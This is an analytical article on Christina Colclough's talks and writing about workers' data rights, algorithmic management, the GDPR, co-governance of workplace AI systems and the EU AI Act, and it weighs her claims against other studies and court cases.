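# Christina Colclough's public talks, podcasts and writing on AI and work

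## Who Christina Colclough is and where she speaks and writes

Christina J. Colclough is a labour-market researcher and a former official of the international trade union movement. She runs the Why Not Lab, a consultancy that works only for progressive organisations, trade unions, public services and governments, according to Social Europe's author page *Christina Colclough*. She speaks and writes about how employers use software and staff data, and how unions can respond.

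In nearly all of her work, Colclough complains that rules and ethical principles for AI address businesses, consumers and to some extent governments, but overlook the people who work under the systems. "Where are the workers?" she asked in *Keeping Work Human with Dr. Christina Colclough*, a spring 2023 interview on the podcast Pondering AI.

Taken literally, this is too strong. European data protection law covers employees too, and she relies on it heavily. The EU AI Act classes hiring and staff-management software as high-risk and places duties on its developers and the employers who use it. In the 2023 interview she objected that the draft Act let management assess its own worker-facing systems, out of the authorities' reach, while consumer products had to meet other requirements. Her account was rough. Under the Act, the provider of a system assesses it, authorities can ask for the documentation,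 and the same self-assessment applies to most of the listed high-risk uses, including consumer credit scoring.

Colclough's criticism was better founded after the Act had passed. In *Protecting Workers’ Rights in Digitalised Workplaces*, an essay from about 2024, she acknowledged the duties the Act places on developers and employers but complained that it does too little for social dialogue, the regular negotiation between employers and unions. So she objects less to what the rules cover than to the standing they give workers as an organised party.

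### From labour research to the Why Not Lab

Before she joined the unions, Colclough was a university researcher who interviewed workers and managers in several countries. She told Pondering AI that workers and shop stewards (union members' workplace representatives) in Britain, France and the United States called management "they", while those in Scandinavia, Germany and the Netherlands mostly said "we", even about cutbacks. She likens the first relationship to boxing, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and the second to dancing, where partners occasionally step on each other's toes. This is an anecdote, not a published finding, but it helps explain her proposals, which work best where an employer is already used to working with a union.

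Her last union post was at UNI Global Union, an international federation of service-sector unions. Carnegie Council gives her title there as director of platform and agency workers, digitalisation and trade. She says her work on AI there dates to 2017, when she and the general secretary were drafting policy on the future of work and people around them treated it as science fiction. She then wrote what she calls the union movement's first principles on workers' data rights and on the ethics of AI. The claim to be first appears in almost the same words in several of her biographies, so it probably comes from her. The data principles are public, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *10 Principles for Workers' Data Rights* (2022) credits them to UNI Global Union.

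She had left UNI by May 2020, when *Empowering Workers in the Digital Future* (2020), an episode of the podcast Exponential View, introduced her as a former director. She said she left because she wanted to dig deeper into the technology than the job allowed.

Colclough's seats on expert bodies have changed, and old biographies present some former ones as current. The main example is her seat at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. OECD's *Christina Jayne Colclough*, a conference page from 2021, lists her on its steering committee, and RSA's *Christina Colclough*, an undated speaker page, describes the seat in the present tense. By spring 2023 she was speaking of it in the past tense. The seat shaped her thinking. In government meetings of that period, she kept hearing about standards and certification, and she began to suspect that regulation was moving from parliaments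 to closed groups of experts.

Her most recent position is a seat on the board of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members come from companies, universities and civil society. Partnership on AI (2025) announced it in a press release listed in its news archive under 14 August 2025. She joined alongside executives from Google DeepMind and IBM, although she complains that industry dominates the standards bodies. In her statement on joining, she spoke of AI that benefits both management and workers.

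The fullest recent biography, FEPS's *Christina Colclough*, from the Foundation for European Progressive Studies, a Brussels think tank, gives the Partnership on AI seat as current. FEPS also lists these as current:

- the OECD's network of AI experts, where she has held a place since about 2020 and where the OECD.AI profile *Christina Colclough* classes her as a trade union representative;
- FAOS, the employment relations research centre at the University of Copenhagen, also since about 2020;
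- a fellowship of the Royal Society of Arts in Britain, which she held by 2023;
- UNESCO's Women4EthicalAI platform, which her biographies of 2020 to 2023 do not mention.

Two older roles are missing from that list and have probably ended. In 2020 and 2021, she listed a role in the UN Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. She was also on the advisory board of Carnegie Council's AI and Equality Initiative by 2021 and was still on it in 2023.

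### Algorithmic management, collective agreements and the GDPR

Colclough uses "AI" broadly. In her essay for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (FES), a German political foundation close to the Social Democrats, she defines it as any data-driven or algorithmic system that processes workers' data and affects their conditions, jobs or rights, which includes shift-planning programs as well as chatbots.

Much of this falls under algorithmic management, the use of software to hire, schedule, monitor, evaluate or dismiss workers, or to advise managers who do. The legal scholars Collins and Atkinson warn that the label can mislead, since human managers sometimes make the decision themselves with an algorithm's help, for example when they rank job candidates. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, cites a European trade union manual's figure that 79% of European firms use some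 form of algorithmic management. A share that high probably includes routine scheduling tools as well as software that picks people for redundancy.

A collective agreement is a contract on pay and conditions that a union negotiates with an employer or an employers' body. In the "dancing" countries, the two sides renegotiate it every two or three years, which gives unions a regular chance to add clauses on technology. Colclough considers such clauses very important because most countries outside Europe give workers few legal rights over data, so a negotiated right would often be their first.

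The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people rights over data about them, including at work. An employer must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before processing personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. The employer must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary, and set out the risks and safeguards. Under Article 15, anyone can also make a data subject access request (DSAR) for the data an organisation holds about them. A delivery driver, for example, could ask for stored location records and ratings.

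Impact assessments and access requests are central to Colclough's essay *Workers' rights* (2020). She tells unions that employers must consult workers on impact assessments, and that very few unions know the assessments exist. She overstates the duty to consult, since Article 35 of the GDPR requires employers to seek the views of the people affected, or of their representatives, only "where appropriate". Her advice on access requests is more solid. The right belongs to the individual, but a union can coordinate requests from many members in the same company.

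### Essays, podcasts, talks and guides, and who pays for them

The largest part of Colclough's output is teaching material, because most unions were "not engaging on this yet", as she told the Internet Health Report (2020). By 2023 she thought many had begun. Her most regular publisher has been Public Services International (PSI), the global federation of public-service unions. It issued her *Digitalisation*, a long union handbook from about 2020 or 2021, and then a series of regional courses. *Our Digital Future* (Colclough and Barria, 2021) is for organisers in the Asia-Pacific region. Johnston and Colclough (2023) wrote for negotiators in Africa and the Middle East, with a companion volume for other regions. In 2025 PSI, Colclough and the FES produced *The Data Lifecycle at Work*, a short illustrated guide.

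The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung supported the series in which Social Europe ran her September 2020 essay, and reprinted the essay in a collection on the future of work. Britain's Trades Union Congress published her study of public services, *Digitisation in the public sector*. She was one of several specialists who helped the British union Prospect with a guide to data protection at work. The charity Trust for London supported the guide, according to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Blog and news*.

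*Europe’s €2 Trillion Lever* (Goudriaan, Vinge and Colclough, 2026) is an essay sponsored by the European Federation of Public Service Unions (EPSU), where Goudriaan is general secretary. It draws on a briefing by Colclough and Hannah Johnston that first appeared in FEPS's book *Algorithmic Rule* and that EPSU later reissued.

There is little sign that the money changes her views. She made the same case to Pondering AI, whose host is a strategic adviser at the software company SAS, according to the programme's page. The sponsorship matters more for the kind of evidence she gathers. For the TUC study, she relied on desk research and interviews with unions and workplace representatives. Interviewees described faulty systems that forced staff to file everything both on screen and on paper, and new recruits who made mistakes because they had not yet learned the workarounds. These reports are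 specific and believable, but the study includes no response from managers or suppliers. Most of her other commissioned pieces are instructions for negotiators, so evidence on whether the negotiating works must come largely from elsewhere.

The table sets out her main dated work by kind.

| Date | Item and venue | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| **Essays** | | |
| 3 September 2020 | *Workers’ rights*, Social Europe | Unions should bargain over data at every stage of its use and share control of the systems |
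| 22 October 2020 | *Towards Workers’ Data Collectives*, IT for Change | Unions should offer members collective control of data about their work |
| About 2024 | *Protecting Workers’ Rights*, FES blog | Employers should have to prove that their systems do no harm, and workers should be able to refuse them |
| 3 June 2026 | *Europe’s €2 Trillion Lever*, Social Europe | Governments should use public contracts to set conditions for technology firms |
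| **Podcasts** | | |
| 27 May 2020 | Exponential View, with Azeem Azhar | Management by algorithm erodes trust, and unions should hire data analysts |
| 13 November 2020 | Carnegie Council, with Wendell Wallach | AI as a tool for workers' empowerment |
| Spring 2023 | Pondering AI, with Kimberly Nevala | AI rules neglect workers, and many managers cannot govern the tools they buy |
| **Talks** | | |
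| 6 February 2021 | OECD panel on the ethics of AI in the workplace | Which safeguards put people first when employers use AI |
| 14 June 2022 | FEPS and FES event, Brussels | Labour in the platform economy |
| January 2023 | Speech in Chile | Many wage earners no longer think of themselves as workers |
| Spring 2023 | Danish parliament | The draft AI Act treated worker-facing and consumer-facing systems differently |
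| 5 November 2025 | FEPS event, Brussels | What AI means for employment |
| **Guides and training** | | |
| About 2020–21 | *Digitalisation*, PSI | Unions must understand data before they can bargain over technology |
| June 2021 | *Our Digital Future*, PSI | Course for digital rights organisers in the Asia-Pacific region |
| March 2023 | PSI course, Ghana | Course for bargaining officers, negotiators and union staff |
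| July 2023 | *Digitisation in the public sector*, TUC | What British unions should demand in policy, bargaining and training |
| 2025 | *The Data Lifecycle at Work*, PSI and FES | Questions and demands for each stage of data use, with a practice case |

The essay *Towards Workers' Data Collectives* (Colclough, 2020) is the most speculative item here, since it proposes an institution that unions would first have to build. A few pieces are undated, including a blog post on public services for the Albert Shanker Institute in the United States and an interview with the Civic Hacker Podcast, which describes her as co-creator of WeClock, an app that lets workers record data about their working day.

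The table covers only a small part of her speaking. The OECD's 2021 page lists over 150 speeches and trainings in three years, and Shanker Institute's *Christina Colclough* lists more than 200, also in three years. Both figures come from her standard biography. Few of these appearances have a public transcript, and for the Brussels events FEPS lists little beyond a title and a date. There is an hour-long recording of the OECD panel, and the Civic Hacker notes link to recorded workshops at the International Labour Organization. Pondering AI published a full transcript of its interview with her, which makes it the best evidence of how she argues aloud.

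She is less careful with numbers there than in her writing. She said industry makes up 99.9% of the standards bodies, which was plainly a figure of speech. Her estimate that outside suppliers provide 90 to 96% of the AI systems in companies came from people she did not name. She said an ISO standard costs tens of thousands of dollars, but a single standard typically sells for at most a few hundred Swiss francs.

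## Her case for workers' rights over data

Colclough put her case most compactly in her Social Europe essay of 3 September 2020. It begins with the pandemic, when employers were bringing in apps and wearables to monitor staff at home or get them back to the workplace, and many employees had to accept the tools or risk losing their jobs. Colclough argues that this widened a power gap that was already growing, because the tools' owners and managers could extract more data from workers and profit from it. She wants unions to negotiate every stage of what she calls the data lifecycle at work and to win a share in governing the systems.

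She gives no figures for the rise in monitoring, but later figures support her claim. *Data Laws at Work* (Dubal, 2025), an essay for the Yale Law Journal Forum, cites a report that worldwide demand for worker-monitoring software grew by 65% between 2019 and 2022.

Colclough explains more clearly in her training material why data should amount to power. In *Bargaining officers, negotiators, and union staff*, a course for PSI, Colclough and Johnston (2023) point out that an employer may know how often someone talks to a colleague or goes to the bathroom, and can turn such records into "facts" about that person's productivity. Workers who do not know that a record exists cannot dispute it. They concede that monitoring is not new, but argue that digital tools are harder to avoid, draw on many sources and analyse the results at once.

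### The four stages of the data lifecycle

To illustrate the stages, Colclough and Johnston imagine a scheduling system for homecare workers. Its main purpose is to increase the number of clients each carer visits, and its second is to please the clients. It learns from past routes, client addresses and satisfaction ratings, then tries to match the best routes with clients' preferences. Their example ends with the schedule, and the later details about storage and sale are further illustration.

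At the collection stage, the employer gathers data with its own tools or from outside sources, often without workers noticing. Colclough wants shop stewards and workers to know about each tool beforehand and to have the right to reject it. The GDPR partly meets this demand by requiring employers to tell workers what they collect and why, to have a legal basis, and to collect only what the purpose requires. Consent rarely counts as a legal basis at work, because people whose jobs depend on saying yes cannot freely refuse. But workers have no general veto. The carers could find out that an app logs their location between visits, but their union would probably have to bargain to keep client ratings out of the system.

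Analysis turns the data into inferences, meaning profiles, scores and predictions. The system might mark one carer as slow and another as a poor match for certain clients. Colclough and Johnston expect carers marked as poor matches to get the worst hours and more of the sickest clients, whose ratings the system treats as less important. Colclough demands that workers be able to see such inferences and correct, block or delete them. The GDPR already lets people see their personal data and correct errors in it. Article 22 also restricts decisions with serious effects that a system makes alone, but it does not cover a rota that a manager has genuinely reviewed.

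Colclough cares where data are stored because location affects which law protects them. In 2020, she feared that trade talks at the World Trade Organization would let companies move data to wherever privacy protection was weakest, then repackage and sell them. She wanted unions to secure stronger rights, by law or agreement, before that happened. The risk now looks less pressing in Europe. The e-commerce text that WTO negotiators settled in July 2024 left out provisions on free data flows, and the GDPR's limits on transfers abroad have had some effect. In 2024, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States. The carers' union would still want to know where the software supplier keeps the location records, and for how long.

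Colclough's last stage, off-boarding, covers the deletion of data and its sale or transfer to other companies. She wants unions to know what data leaves the firm and who receives it, and to be able to object to the transfer or even block it. She also wants data and inferences deleted once they have served their purpose. She cites the GDPR's data minimisation rule, Article 5(1)(c), but Article 5(1)(e) supports this demand more directly because it bars employers from keeping identifiable data longer than the purpose requires. An access request can also reveal who has received the data, but the GDPR does not give a union the power to stop a sale. If the care company changed suppliers, the old one might keep the carers' scores and offer them to other employers, unless an agreement required it to delete them.

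### Inferences, impact assessments and access requests

Colclough puts most weight on inferences because employers act on them. They can affect shifts, pay, and who gets hired, promoted or fired, so a carer who sees her location log but not her score is missing the more important information. Inferences also affect people who never supplied the data. As Colclough and Johnston explain, a prediction about one worker draws on the records of others who resemble her, so one person's willingness to share data can harm someone else's prospects, a problem that individual consent cannot solve.

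Her essay is slightly inconsistent about the law on inferences. She first says that workers lack rights over them, but near the end says that inferences count as personal data if they identify someone, so GDPR rights apply. The second statement is closer to a later court ruling. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered the ride-hailing firm Ola to explain the main criteria behind automated decisions about its drivers, in a case over their "fraud probability scores" and "earning profiles". Grouping workers poses a harder problem. Dubal describes how a firm might sort workers into bands of people who behave alike, run its system on the bands, and decide that it needs no impact assessment because it is no longer using personal data.

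Unions can start with two existing tools to get at inferences. In a piece for the TUC Digital Lab, Colclough argued that impact assessments give workers a powerful way to oversee technology. Prospect's *Data Protection Impact Assessments*, the 2020 guide she helped with, explains how a union representative might use them. The representative asks which assessments the employer has already made, whom it consulted, and how it will review systems that keep learning. Prospect adds that the employer should not rely on an assessment from the software's maker. The carers' union could use the consultation to ask whether client preferences would disadvantage minority staff, before those preferences affected anyone's rota.

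The weakness is that employers decide whether an assessment is due. In *Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond*, a study for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, Gaudio and Nogarede (2025) cite an OECD survey in which 69% of employers said their algorithmic systems did not process workers' personal data. That is hardly credible, and managers who believe their systems process no such data will not start an assessment.

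The second tool is the coordinated access request, which lets the union compare the replies. Two hundred carers' files, for example, might show that part-timers get most of the bad rotas, which a single file could not show. Colclough says unions would need legal and data experts for this. They would also need patience, since some firms have answered requests in formats that a computer cannot read, according to Dubal, and Uber released telematics records (sensor data about driving) in 2019 but not in 2020 or 2021.

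Few workers or unions use the formal routes. Article 80 of the GDPR allows certain non-profit bodies to complain on people's behalf, but in a study of ten EU countries, Gaudio and Nogarede found that the article remains largely unused and that no country has fully implemented it. Bavaria's data protection authority received fewer than five complaints per 100,000 workers in 2024.

### Workers' data collectives and WeClock

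Seven weeks after the Social Europe essay, Colclough developed the idea in *Towards Workers' Data Collectives*. Members would pool data on their pay, contracts, skills, hours, location and speed of work, along with the inferences their employers had made about them. An elected board, which could consist of members or outside experts, would control the data under statutes that set out the collective's purposes. It might compare hours worked with hours paid to find wage theft, for example. The statutes could also rule out some uses, such as access by union-busting firms. A public regulator would audit the collectives and settle disputes.

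She says unions must first get gaps in the law closed and negotiate much better data rights with employers. Otherwise workers would have little data to pool. Article 20 of the GDPR lets people transfer data they have provided, but not data an employer has inferred about them. Even European workers would have to obtain those inferences through individual access requests.

Parts of the plan do not fit together well. Colclough condemns the trade in predictions about people, yet she would let each collective decide whether to sell datasets. She suggests that credit unions host the data, and quotes a 2019 paper she co-wrote that called it "technically and legally straightforward" for them to hold members' data. But she also says in the same essay that the legal structures for pooling data are not really in place. A single store of members' pay, movements and ratings would also attract thieves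 and hostile employers. She proposes "elaborate" security to protect it, which costs money. She calls the collective a dream, but also "neither utopian nor unattainable".

One small part of the plan already exists, an app called WeClock. Colclough led the team behind it while she was at UNI, and the Guardian Project, a non-profit that makes privacy software, built it. The app addresses a complaint in UNI Global Union's *Redefining work* (2019) that unions had only anecdotes to prove that people worked far beyond their paid hours. It uses a phone's sensors to record data such as location, movement and app use. In *Workers taking control of our own data*, a launch notice from the British media union Bectu, Prospect's research director compared WeClock to a Fitbit for workers and said that data leave the app only if the user agrees.

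Dan Calacci, an MIT researcher who helped develop the app, used data from a New York trial of it to show how often workers came within six feet of one another, which mattered during the pandemic. Calacci told the Internet Health Report (2022) about pilots with American unions and a workshop where union leaders from the Global South were collecting evidence of wage theft.

WeClock is still available, but few people seem to use it. AppGoblin's *WeClock*, a page on an app-tracking site, estimates that the Android version has about 1,800 installs and 67 monthly users, and lists its last update as 13 May 2024. The estimates leave out iPhones, for which the App Store's *WeClock* page still offers a free version. Monthly users are also an imperfect measure, because a campaign might need the app for only a few weeks. Even so, the numbers are very low for an app that HIIG's *Empowering workers with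 data*, a blog post from a Berlin internet research institute, calls a widely cited example. Worker representatives at an HIIG workshop said they often did not know what data and methods were available, and struggled to get data from management.

A narrower project by Calacci, the Shipt Calculator, worked better. It let people who shopped for the delivery app Shipt text in screenshots of their pay. Using data from hundreds of them, the organisers showed that a new algorithm had cut pay significantly for 41% of the workers in the study. This supports Colclough's belief in pooled data, but the organisers had one clear question and could answer it without building a permanent institution.

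### Do data rights give workers power?

In *What do data rights do for workers?*, Dencik, Brand and Murphy (2024) examined how British unions were using the idea of data rights. They reviewed six union documents from 2018 to 2021 and, during 2021, interviewed senior officials from 15 union organisations, deliberately looking beyond platform work. They cite Colclough's essay among the calls for data rights. They conclude that these rights help mainly where workers already have a real say. Elsewhere, the rights can distract unions from building power and may even make oppressive technology look legitimate. One official worried that by helping to govern a system, "you are sort of sanctioning its use", but also thought that taking part might bring more control.

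This is a reasonable worry, but the study does not show that it has happened. Dencik and colleagues did not compare unions that pursued data rights with unions that ignored them, and they found some of their interviewees through existing contacts. Their examples of success also resemble what Colclough recommends. The Communication Workers Union accepted a system for scanning in and out at Royal Mail on condition that the data would not affect pay. Unison and Prospect reached an agreement with the Environment Agency over surveillance in engineers' vans.

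Dubal has harder evidence because she follows what happened after workers won. The App Drivers and Couriers Union and the non-profit Worker Info Exchange brought GDPR cases against Uber and Ola on behalf of eleven drivers in Britain, the Netherlands and Portugal. James Farrar, a former Uber driver, had founded Worker Info Exchange after an earlier dispute over his employment status. In that dispute, Uber used its own records to argue that he turned down 60% of the rides it sent him in a 91-hour week, and he realised that he needed the data himself.

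The Amsterdam court ruled largely for the drivers in April 2023. Ola then handed over material that one advocate called "horse shit", and its rules on pay and dismissal had changed since the drivers first asked. By early 2025, Uber had not given an adequate explanation and was paying penalties instead. Worker Info Exchange got some drivers their jobs back through individual requests, but the court victories did little to stop arbitrary dismissals or unpredictable pay.

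Dubal's explanation is that these systems judge workers against one another and keep changing the rules. If every driver learned how to get the best rides and acted on it, the method would stop working. Dubal wants the law to ban harmful practices outright, as it bans pay below the minimum wage, and would not let automated systems set wages or dismiss people. Her argument also weakens Colclough's case for a right to correct inferences. In a ranking, correcting one driver's score pushes another driver down, so the right may help individuals without helping drivers as a group.

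Platform drivers are a hard test, though, because companies often treat them as self-employed and many have no collective agreement to back up a legal victory. Colclough has always said that data rights should be collective and that unions must bargain for more than the law provides. In *Know your data protection rights*, a British union guide, Colclough and Gilbert (2021) use legal entitlements as a baseline for working out what unions still need to negotiate. The negotiating tool that she and Johnston describe goes well beyond access to data. It helps unions set limits on invasive systems, on what management may collect, and on which kinds of profiling workers will accept. A union that won such limits from an employer would have something like Dubal's bans, but only at that employer.

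There is some evidence that data claims can strengthen unions. Gaudio and Nogarede report that unions seem more involved in GDPR cases where bargaining is weak, as in platform work, because the claims help them mobilise and recruit. Farrar, who has seen the limits of the lawsuits first-hand, still calls data rights "part of building worker power".

But bargaining leaves many people out. By Dubal's figure, about 77% of EU workers do not belong to a union. Collective agreements cover many of them, but even in Germany only around 45% of workers have a works council. In Britain, an official of the Communication Workers Union told Dencik and colleagues that agreements on technology are not legally binding, so employers can drop them when they no longer suit. Workers without a union or an enforceable agreement would gain more from a legal ban. Colclough also wants better laws, and in the 2020 essay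 she endorses a call to outlaw the trade in predictions about people, but most of her demands at the four stages are for unions to negotiate.

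## Her case for joint control of workplace systems

An agreed limit on data does little if nobody checks the software once it is running, and Colclough thinks that in many companies nobody does. She explained why on Kimberly Nevala's podcast Pondering AI in April 2023.

Colclough gives the example of a hiring tool. Senior executives decide the company needs one, perhaps because a competitor has one or a consultant recommended it. They ask the IT department to choose and buy it, and the human resources department then uses it. None of them is clearly responsible for checking whether the tool suits the company or is learning the wrong things. Colclough calls this "managerial fuzz". One chief executive told her that his managers had no time to learn how to govern such tools, because the company introduced a new one every four months on average.

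Outside suppliers make the problem worse. In their training course for PSI, Johnston and Colclough (2023) point out that the supplier's contract determines whether an employer can adjust an algorithm. Someone Colclough interviewed for the TUC described a freedom of information request asking who had developed and supplied a public system. The authority refused it, citing commercial sensitivity. Interviewees also felt that their managers had little say over what the systems were for, so the manager a shop steward normally deals with may know as little as the steward.

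Most of this is anecdote, but it fits the findings of an OECD survey of managers in six countries, published in 2025. Unclear accountability was among the managers' main worries about algorithmic management.

Colclough wants employers to give workers a whistleblower line and tell them which department is responsible for a system, how it assesses the system and when workers can comment. But an employer could do all of this and still make every decision alone. Her larger proposal is co-governance, in which workers' representatives help assess and control the system.

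### Who sits at the table and what they check

Colclough's most detailed plan, in her TUC report, covers public services. Before a system starts, its developer or supplier would assess its effects on human rights, and the public service that will use it would make a separate assessment. Both would consult the people affected and publish the results. An advisory board would then recommend features and safeguards. Unions, central and local management, developers, suppliers and the public would have seats on the board in equal proportions.

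Once the system is running, a governance body replaces the board. The developers and suppliers leave, and the members are managers, staff who use the system daily, and representatives of the workers or citizens it affects. It oversees repeated impact assessments, handles complaints and logs its decisions. It also gives final approval to technical changes that follow from the assessments. The public authority must ensure both managers and worker representatives have the skills for the job.

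In her 2020 essay, Colclough says the parties should ask whether the system fulfils its purpose, whether it is biased and how they could reduce the bias, what trade-offs they have negotiated, and whether it complies with the law. They should also log the outcomes they predicted and those that occurred. For example, if the homecare employer had predicted that its scheduling software would cut travel time without changing who got the worst shifts, the carers' union could check this a year later. Without a record of the prediction, management could claim to have expected whatever happened.

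The plan leaves open difficult questions about power. On the advisory board, managers, developers and suppliers would outnumber the unions. Colclough gives the later body a veto over technical changes but no rule for settling a deadlock. German law, by contrast, gives works councils a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor staff, and a conciliation committee decides if the two sides cannot agree.

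Joint control also complicates liability. Colclough wants collective agreements to make management liable for all harm from a system, intended or not. That protects workers' representatives from blame for a system they did not choose. But if the governance body rejected a repair and someone suffered as a result, management would be liable for a decision it had not made alone. Employers would probably demand the final say in return.

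She also proposes a clause barring management from using a system if managers cannot explain how it reaches its results. Read strictly, the clause would exclude a lot of machine-learning software, which even its developers can only partly explain. A more workable version would require management to explain the data, the main criteria and the reasons for a particular decision.

### Participatory deployment

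In participatory design, workers and managers decide together what system they need and then design it. Colclough likes the idea but thinks it has little chance where companies buy standard software. At a workshop she co-hosted, she and some of the method's theorists discussed whether to speak instead of "participatory deployment", in which workers would help decide what the employer may use the software for, and within what limits.

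On the Pondering AI podcast, she gave the example of a tool that shows managers where miners, drivers or homecare workers are. Workers might welcome it for their safety, as long as the employer never uses the location data to evaluate them. If they take the device home, it must stop collecting data when their shift ends.

The two conditions differ in how much they depend on the supplier. An employer can promise not to use location data in appraisals without the supplier's help, much as Royal Mail agreed not to use scanning data in pay decisions. Stopping collection after work requires a setting in the software, and someone has to check that it works. This is why Colclough wants public contracts to guarantee joint access to the data and a right to demand changes. A small employer that rents a standard product will rarely have the bargaining power to get these terms.

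### From a question to a contract clause

The *Co-Governance Guide*, which Public Services International (PSI) developed with the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung and Colclough, is a checklist of 27 questions for union representatives to ask management. PSI lists it under 6 October 2025. The version in Colclough's 2023 TUC report had 19 questions under seven themes, and the new one adds training as an eighth theme.

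| Theme | Questions | What representatives ask, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, tenders and supplier contracts | 5 | Which systems affect workers, and what is each one for? |
| Responsibility | 4 | Which manager is responsible, and can that manager explain the system? |
| Harms and benefits | 4 | Did management assess the effects beforehand, and will it do so again? |
| Data protection and rights | 3 | What happens to workers' rights if their data go abroad? |
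| Right of redress | 2 | How can workers challenge a decision made with an algorithm's help? |
| System adjustment | 3 | What does the contract provide if the system harms workers? |
| Training, skills and competencies | 3 | What must managers and workers learn in order to assess the system? |
| Co-governance | 3 | How can workers take part continuously and share the gains? |

Representatives first note which questions the law or an existing agreement already answers. Johnston and Colclough advise them to write down the replies they expect and compare them with management's answers. If a manager does not know an answer, the two sides agree on a deadline for providing it. Colclough reports that managers who faced an earlier version of the checklist were hesitant at first, most likely because they did not have the answers. The checklist is therefore also an easy way to test for managerial fuzz.

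The answers then help the union draft contract language. One question is who designed and owns the systems, and who the developers and suppliers are. The guide's model clause requires management to tell all workers, before it introduces a technology, which developers or suppliers have access to their personal data. Unlike the question, the clause is enforceable, but it doesn't require management to disclose who owns the system or to name suppliers without access to personal data. It also sets no penalty if management fails to disclose the required information.

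A second, stronger clause, in the TUC report, would let workers without being penalised seek redress against any management decision that an algorithm assisted. This would include a rota that a manager has reviewed, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover.

Neither clause gives workers joint control. Most of the 27 questions are requests for information, and even those under the last theme only invite management to suggest how workers might be involved. A union that wanted the governance body from the TUC report would have to bargain for it separately.

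Unions have plenty of contract language to borrow from. According to Global Deal's *Responsible adoption of artificial intelligence through collective bargaining agreements*, PSI's Digital Bargaining Hub, an online collection of clauses, grew from around 140 entries at its launch in April 2023 to more than 500. The hub also contains laws, union guidance and proposed wording, and it covers subjects such as telework, so unions have won fewer than 500 clauses on AI. A database from UNI Europa and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, limited to collective agreements on AI and algorithmic management, held 23.

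Some official advice now resembles her method. The Welsh Government's *Managing technology that manages people* (2025) tells employers and unions to agree on a framework for auditing a system before they use it, then check whether it works as intended and whether unplanned risks have appeared. The TUC's *Guidance on using AI and algorithmic management in the Welsh public sector* asks management to record who is responsible for each system and to include unions at every step. Both are guidance, so employers can ignore them.

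### Las Vegas, Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

In a 2023 essay for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Colclough and Kate Lappin of PSI used three cases to argue for inclusive governance, which extends co-governance to other affected groups.

The most encouraging example concerns hotel housekeepers in Las Vegas. Their employer gave them phones with an app that listed the rooms to clean, and managers could change the list from a tablet at any moment. The housekeepers ended up walking much further. They recorded where the app sent them and mapped the zigzag routes. Thousands of them then won contract terms through the Culinary Union that let them keep the phones but decide the order of the rooms.

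The housekeepers' case is a good example of participatory deployment, since the tool stayed and the workers changed the rules for using it. Colclough and Lappin call it participatory design, but the housekeepers did not design the app. The case also shows that workers can find a fault that managers have missed or tolerated. It is weaker evidence for co-governance, because the workers had no part in assessing the app beforehand and got their change by bargaining after the harm. The Culinary Union is also one of the strongest local unions in the United States, with around 60,000 members, and a weaker union might not have won the change with the same maps.

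Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that demanded welfare repayments from around half a million people. It spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and treated any mismatch with the fortnightly income they had reported as a sign of overpayment. This simple arithmetic gave wrong results for anyone with irregular work. Colclough and Lappin date the court ruling against the scheme to 2018, but the Federal Court declared a debt calculated this way unlawful in November 2019.

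The Community and Public Sector Union, which represents staff who run the welfare system, had repeatedly raised concerns about Robodebt and faced accusations of illegal strike action. It later negotiated clauses that let workers blow the whistle on unethical uses of algorithms. Colclough and Lappin do not report that anyone has used them. The clauses would protect staff who speak up, but Robodebt went ahead despite warnings. A royal commission found in 2023 that officials had received legal advice against the method before the scheme began. Officials could have ignored an advisory board in the same way. A body that could refuse approval might have stopped the scheme, but ministers would have had to agree to create it.

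The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Its risk model, which selected claims for checks, used nationality as a factor. Colclough said on Pondering AI that representatives of the affected groups would have spotted the discrimination much earlier. That is plausible if the authority had shown them the factors. But much of the damage came from a harsh reading of the law, under which parents could lose a whole year's benefit over a small error. The highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019. A better risk model would have changed who was checked, but not the penalty.

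The essay also blames a second algorithmic system for the removal of nearly 1,700 children from their homes. This is a serious error. The number matches an official count of children from affected families who were placed in care, but that count did not show that the scandal caused the placements. In the Netherlands, family judges order forced removals.

Colclough and Lappin conclude that the two welfare scandals "never would have happened" had their principles been in place. Their evidence does not support that certainty. OECD surveys of finance and manufacturing in seven countries, published in 2023, provide better evidence that consultation helps. Workers whose employers consulted them about new technology were more likely to say that AI had improved their working conditions. But this is a correlation, and employers who consult their staff may also treat them better in other ways.

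### Her objections to certification

While Colclough was developing her model, governments were moving towards certification. Under the draft EU AI Act, a high-risk system could enter the European market if it met set requirements, and she heard similar plans at the OECD, the G7 and the EU-US Trade and Technology Council. On the podcast Pondering AI, she asked how anyone could certify a system that keeps changing unless someone also kept checking it. She also suspected that regulation was moving into private hands, partly because industry dominated the closed bodies that write the standards.

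The Act as adopted in 2024 partly answers the first objection. A supplier must monitor its system after sale and repeat its assessment after a substantial modification, unless it planned for the change in the original assessment. Employers must monitor the system in use, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. The oversight duty is aimed at much the same problem as managerial fuzz.

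Colclough's contrast between worker-facing and consumer-facing systems is mistaken, and a late change to the Act doesn't explain the error. The European Commission's *Article 43* provides for self-assessment by the supplier, which covers both employment and essential services according to *EU AI Act conformity assessment*. An earlier text of the Act, reproduced in Algolia's *Article 43*, also includes this self-assessment. Colclough would have had a stronger argument if she had complained that hiring software doesn't need an independent check before it goes on sale.

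The adopted Act also requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Employers do not have to negotiate with them. Public employers must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, but most private employers do not have to. Countries and collective agreements can give workers stronger protections, so the Act allows co-governance without requiring it.

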